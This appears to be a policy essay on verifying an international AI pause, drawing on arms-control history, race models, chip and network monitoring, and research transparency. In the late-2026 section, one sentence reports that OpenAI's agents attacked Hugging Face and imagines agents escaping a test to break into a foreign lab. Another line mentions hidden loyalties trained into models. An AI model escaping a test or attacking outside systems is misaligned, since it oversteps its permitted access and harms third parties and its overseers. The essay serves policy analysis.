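The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, survived far more serious deception. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous covert weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The American government publicly said it suspected a violation, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969 and never restarted it. It had little reason to, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use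 for biological ones.

The superpowers also mostly kept to the missile limits of the SALT agreements until 1986, despite long disputes about what each was concealing. In these cases, a party unsure of the other's compliance could usually wait safely, because a single hidden violation was unlikely to give the violator a decisive advantage quickly.

The record may also undercount false suspicions. An occupying army confirmed that Iraq had disarmed by searching the country and capturing the government's tapes. Without an invasion, many officials might still believe that the weapons existed. Historians could correct the British forecast of 1909 because finished battleships are easy to count. A false suspicion about a secret laboratory could go uncorrected for decades, and histories would then record it as a violation or an open question.

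The suspicious party in all five cases was Britain, the United States or a group that included one of them. This partly reflects which governments have opened their archives. The cases therefore show a good deal about how those two countries interpret their rivals' secrecy, but much less about how Russia, China or Iran interprets American secrecy, which a pause in AI would also depend on.

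## What can be kept visible, and at what cost

In some models of technology races, rivals take bigger risks when they know more about each other. The parties to a pause therefore have to choose carefully which facts to show each other if they want it to last.

### How knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a safe AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

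Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and *e* is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams then take large risks, but they seldom win. If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to 1. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead, its rival could overtake it at any safety level above 0.1, so the leader chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

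For two teams, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Disaster is least likely when the teams don't even know their own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the last two columns matter more. Between them, sharing knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other.

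Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model to races in which the stronger side can lose through bad luck. They use the term decisiveness for how reliably a small lead in performance wins. A state whose performance is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 99% when it is 10.

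When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

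A race for a decisive capability could still have low decisiveness, with the outcome depending mostly on luck. But if AI did most of the research on its own successors, a small lead might grow by itself, and public knowledge of capabilities could then be dangerous.

### Capability levels and compliance

Neither model includes an agreement. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does, and the information is about the teams' capabilities. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about publishing capability levels, but not to hide whether a forbidden training run is under way. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

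A more recent model lets rivals respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. If either firm's capability goes beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

Two equally capable firms do better by slowing together to the speed of safety research if

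*yearly risk from racing ≥ (1 − speed of safety research) × growth of profits when both race*

The yearly risk here is the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. For example, if racing makes both firms' profits grow at 40% a year and safety research moves at half speed, slowing down lowers their growth by 20 percentage points. Both would gain from slowing down if racing carried a risk of more than about 18% a year.

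The firms may still race. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm's best choice is to do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Hidden progress makes holding back harder to sustain, because a firm whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If the delay is six months and safety research slows firms to half of full speed, a firm that cheated would be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival saw anything.

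Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model makes no money and poses no danger until its owner deploys it. Developers already use unreleased models to speed up their research, so the temptation to hide progress is probably greater than their analysis implies.

The three models are compatible. Before any agreement, telling a close rival exactly how close it is may make both sides reckless. Once there is an agreement, each side needs to see quickly whether the other is complying. But if the agreement limits capability, information about compliance overlaps with information about how close the rivals are, because only a test of B's models can show that they are below the limit.

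The parties could reduce the overlap by disclosing only whether each model is below the limit. Suppose the limit is a score of 100, A's best model scores 90, and B's scores 92. If inspectors report only that both models are below 100, neither side learns that the race is nearly tied. But A also can't tell whether B is two months or two years from the limit, so it doesn't know how long it can safely wait when a signal is unclear. Reporting scores in broad bands would be a compromise.

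### How Cold War agreements limited concealment

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that limited secrecy without ending it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither allowed inspections. Each side used its own national technical means, mainly satellites, to check that the other complied.

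In both agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices. If the Soviets already built submarines under a roof, they could continue, but they could not start covering missile silos to hide them.

A pause in AI could use this distinction between old and new secrecy. Developers have withheld their training methods for years, for commercial reasons, and would resist disclosing them. An honest party could more easily promise not to add new concealment, such as moving chips to unmarked buildings or ending reports on internal models. That promise would also give a rival reason to take a sudden silence seriously, a reason it lacks while companies are free to go silent whenever they like.

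The superpowers also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both sides met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise an ambiguous activity there before deciding that it was a violation. In 1973 American satellites spotted new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets replied that they were launch-control centres, and the Americans agreed after collecting more intelligence of their own. The Soviets complained that large shelters over American missile silos hid them from view. The Americans answered that the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but in 1977 they cut the size of the shelters by about half.

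The commission could not force a violator to admit cheating. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned radars of that type. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The question about the silos took about four years to settle, even though the Soviet answer was true. Both sides could tolerate these delays because neither a few extra silos nor one radar would have changed the balance of power quickly.

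SALT II, signed in June 1979, led to a dispute about what counts as concealment. During a test flight, a missile radios performance data, called telemetry, to the ground. The other side can intercept it and estimate how heavy a load the missile can carry. SALT II restricted changes to existing missiles and allowed each side only one new type of light long-range missile, so the Americans needed telemetry to check compliance. They had just lost two listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution.

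SALT II, which the United States never ratified, allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification. The Soviets encrypted a great deal, and the Americans complained. According to accounts of the talks, the Soviets then asked which data the Americans needed, and the Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept.

The START treaty of 1991 largely removed the ambiguity by banning nearly all encryption of telemetry and requiring each side to give the other recordings of its test flights. For AI, this suggests that a short list of things that must stay visible would work better than a general ban on obstructing verification, because a party could report a violation without revealing an intelligence source.

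Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest monitoring systems for nuclear weapons had all replaced weaker ones. The weaker systems failed mostly by missing sites that states had not declared, as in Iraq before 1991. The strongest system of each type has had no known major failure, but these systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Baker recommends starting with a limited monitoring system for AI and giving it legal powers that governments can expand quickly.

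### Checks that need little goodwill

Some checks on AI would work even if a developer wanted to hide its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of verification, each of which might eventually confirm compliance by itself. The table combines some of them and adds chip counting, which several of them depend on.

| Check | What the watched state has to accept | Readiness |
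|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Nothing | In use |
| Counting chips and declared data centres | Declarations and inspectors | Mostly familiar methods |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Protected contact between its staff and outsiders | Needs little preparation, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Sensors and network taps | Devices attached to its machines | Important parts do not exist yet |
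| Security features inside chips | Trusted features in existing or replacement chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |

Chip counting is useful because advanced chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, so inspectors can look for them without searching much of the rest of the economy. The state would declare where its large data centres are, and inspectors would check that the declared chips were there. They would also have to look for undeclared sites, using satellite images, suppliers' records and tips from intelligence agencies.

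Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, so the parties could also attach a network tap, which records the data passing between chips. The developer would declare which programs it had run, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on a small group of computers that both sides trusted. If the result didn't match the recording, the declaration would be false. The inspectors would also check that the declared work accounted for all the time the chips had been running.

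An automated check like this could reveal as little as a yes or a no. That would reduce the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between what inspectors must see to verify a deal and what a state can safely show. Such a check also fits the models of races, because each side would learn whether the other was complying without learning how strong it was.

Another way to protect secrets is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement about a calculation without revealing the calculation. In early 2025, these proofs took far too much computing to be practical for large models. Baker and colleagues estimate that producing one took about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model normally.

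They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the chips, sensors and taps until engineers have made much more progress. Their paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Support for the engineering work is also growing. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI.

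None of these checks would reliably reveal a better algorithm. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and showing that a new method works may take far less than that. The method may also be small enough for a researcher to memorize and take elsewhere. Extending the checks to small experiments would be very intrusive. A hundred expensive gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so monitoring projects of that size would mean monitoring consumer hardware.

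That leaves insiders and spies to reveal a hidden advance. The parties could also limit the damage from one by keeping the total number of chips low, so that even a much better method would have little hardware to run on.

Barnett and Scher argue that states should make some agreements before secret projects exist. For example, states could agree to an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or the major powers could start tracking the location of every AI chip now. A register that starts late can't show where earlier chips went, which is the problem the IAEA has with Iran's centrifuges.

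An early agreement would also be easier to accept in one respect, because a government that has not yet built a hidden data centre gives up little by promising not to, while one that has would have to destroy it or lie. States might still refuse, since a bunker also protects a data centre from attack. If rivals were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an honest state could want one for that reason alone.

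### How open the research should be

The AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, *AI 2040*, would allow some AI research to continue. In 2026 its staff compared several rules for who could see that research:

- Under total research transparency, nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would be public. Developers would still protect the finished models' weights and some of the training data.
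- Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside secure sites with American and Chinese auditors. The public would see only reports that both governments had approved, possibly with parts removed.
- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside, so the rest of the world would have to rely on the auditors' judgement.

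A further option, banning all large-scale AI research, would leave few new algorithms to hide or show.

The staff guessed roughly how much algorithmic progress would leak in each case, and they stress that they are not security experts. A leak helps a covert project because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Suppose that permitted research makes training ten times as efficient during the pause, and that a covert project makes no discoveries of its own. If 67% of that progress leaks, measured on a logarithmic scale, the covert project's chips become about 4.7 times as productive (10^0.67).

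| Rule | Guessed leak | Covert project's gain if research improves efficiency tenfold | Gain if it improves efficiency twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency, even though it would help covert projects most, because it worries more about bad regulation than about cheating. If only companies and a few officials could see the research, governments would depend on the companies for advice on how to regulate them. Publication would let academics, competitors and the public find mistakes in arguments that a model is safe. It would also make it harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

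Openness could also reduce the temptation to race or cheat. A company gains much less by racing to find a better algorithm if its competitors can copy it at once. A government trying to hide a forbidden run among permitted ones would have to fool everyone who read the public records, instead of a small team of auditors.

The AI Futures Project would narrow the gap between the most open rule and the most secret one by restricting the discovery of new algorithms. If permitted research only doubles efficiency, the gap shrinks from more than threefold to less than 1.5-fold, as the last column of the table shows. But someone would have to enforce the restriction, and the discovery of algorithms is the hardest thing to monitor.

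The weights would need protection too. The plan would limit the data leaving each research site to about a megabyte a second. Copying out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take almost 12 days if the transfer used the whole connection. The limit would slow a thief down, but it could not protect the weights by itself.

A METR employee who writes for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, supports total transparency after trying to assess the risks at AI companies without it. METR had to draw up its questions in advance and show how each one related to the risk. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the plans, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. The employee concedes that total transparency would destroy enormously valuable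 trade secrets and much of the American lead over China, and thinks the world will probably have to settle for less transparency.

One government might still share secrets in exchange for another's restraint. In the model behind *The IAEA Solution*, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can sustain itself, but when the reward for leading is large, whether it does depends on the size of the gap between the two countries. Publishing algorithms could be one way for the United States to share discoveries with China under such a deal.

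Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* mainly criticizes this concession. He argues that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring can help both sides verify that a deal is being kept, but it can't make them want the deal. The AI Futures team seems to accept much of this, since it gives its own plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

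Friedman also disputes that the plan would work without trust, because the two governments would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. *AI 2040* proposes placing some data centres where the rival could easily destroy them, to deter cheating. Friedman warns that in a false alarm, each side might seize or destroy these data centres before the other acted.

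Human judgement is a problem even when the instruments work. Someone has to decide whether 2,000 missing chips are a clerical error or the start of a covert project. An official who helped negotiate the pause may not want to believe it is failing, and one who opposed it may be too quick to believe so. Publishing the evidence gives outsiders a chance to correct both biases, but also exposes every anomaly to politicians who might gain from a crisis.

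### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Existing arrangements reveal much less than any of these proposals would. The most intrusive one uses embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access to its staff and unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

METR's earlier work shows how little an evaluator may be able to share. In its first embedded exercise, one METR employee tested a company's defences for three weeks and could not tell his own manager how it was going. For a larger report on several companies, only a small group inside METR could discuss the companies' answers during the months when the companies were deciding what to remove.

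METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October went much further, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Chinese officials who read the published findings would have to trust both an American organisation and the American company that edited them. An evaluator at Anthropic also can't say anything about a project elsewhere. The external auditors that the White House accord requires by 31 December may have the same limits.

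Embedded evaluators could become more useful to a rival if governments agreed on a few facts that companies could not redact, such as whether a training run above a certain size had occurred. Laws like California's already require companies to give officials some information about internal models, but those officials don't share it with Beijing.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September deals with a different danger. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese laboratory, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the American government could use the channel to explain that this was an accident. If Beijing believed the explanation, it might not wrongly suspect a deliberate attack. The channel can't reveal anything that the reporting government doesn't know or wants to hide.

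The dialogue between the two governments could develop into something like the Standing Consultative Commission, but so far there is no limit on AI development for either side to ask about. The understanding announced in November, on human involvement in military decisions, would be very hard to check because it concerns how officers use a system rather than its size. Talks can still help by settling in advance which activities would count as violations and who should answer questions about them.

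### Responding to a doubtful signal

Suppose the two sides have agreed to a pause, and A's satellites show unexplained power lines at a site in B. Baker and colleagues list several responses short of ending the agreement. A could ask for an explanation, investigate the site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, or insist that B switch off some data centres until the question is settled. For small or repeated violations, A could also impose a partial penalty. Barnett and Scher likewise advise against large jumps in severity between responses.

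A should usually begin by asking B about an anomaly, because asking has little downside and many anomalies have innocent explanations. A should also look for a second, independent source. In the example where B cheats in one year out of twenty and A's analysts are right nine times out of ten, a single alarm raises the chance that B is cheating from 5% to 32%. If a second source of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 81%, and if it finds nothing, the chance falls back to 5%.

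Sources corroborate each other only if they can be wrong for different reasons. American claims before 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. A dozen reports based on his account would have been no stronger evidence than one.

Every check takes time, during which a real cheat can continue. The delays below are invented, but they show how the costs differ.

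| Response | Delay before A acts | Other price |
|---|---|---|
| Ask B for an explanation | 1 month | Warns a cheat to hide the evidence |
| Look for a second source | 1 month | Takes satellites and spies away from other sites |
| Inspect the site closely | 2 months | Reveals some of B's secrets |
| Have B switch off suspect data centres | None, if the treaty already provides for it | Heavy losses for B if it is honest, and no effect on sites A hasn't found |
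| Prepare openly to restart A's own programme | None | B may think that A is leaving |

If A took the first three steps one after another, it would use up four months. If it asked its question, tasked its satellites and sent its inspectors at the same time, it would need only two. The difference matters more as the response window shrinks. In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time that is left for a response. These delays would multiply it as follows:

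| Response window | Steps taken together (2 months) | Steps taken in turn (4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8.6 months | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 5.7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |

With a window of four months or less, A could not finish the slower sequence in time at all.

Reversible preparations can recover some of that time. Suppose the response window is 14 months because A needs 10 months to prepare a response. If A cuts those 10 months to six by reserving chips and staff while it waits for B's explanation, the window grows to 18 months. But B will see those preparations and may remember that the Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume nuclear testing in 1961. A would have to announce what it was doing and why, and stop if B's explanation proved sound.

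Switching off data centres is the only response in the table that stops a suspected violation while A investigates, so it becomes more valuable as the window shrinks. The parties would have to agree on it beforehand, because arguing about it during a crisis would use up the time it is meant to save. Even with the noisy alarm that goes off falsely in 16% of years, an honest B would face a two-month shutdown about once every six years and lose less than 3% of its computing time. That is a small loss if the alternative is a race. However, a covert data centre would keep running during a shutdown.
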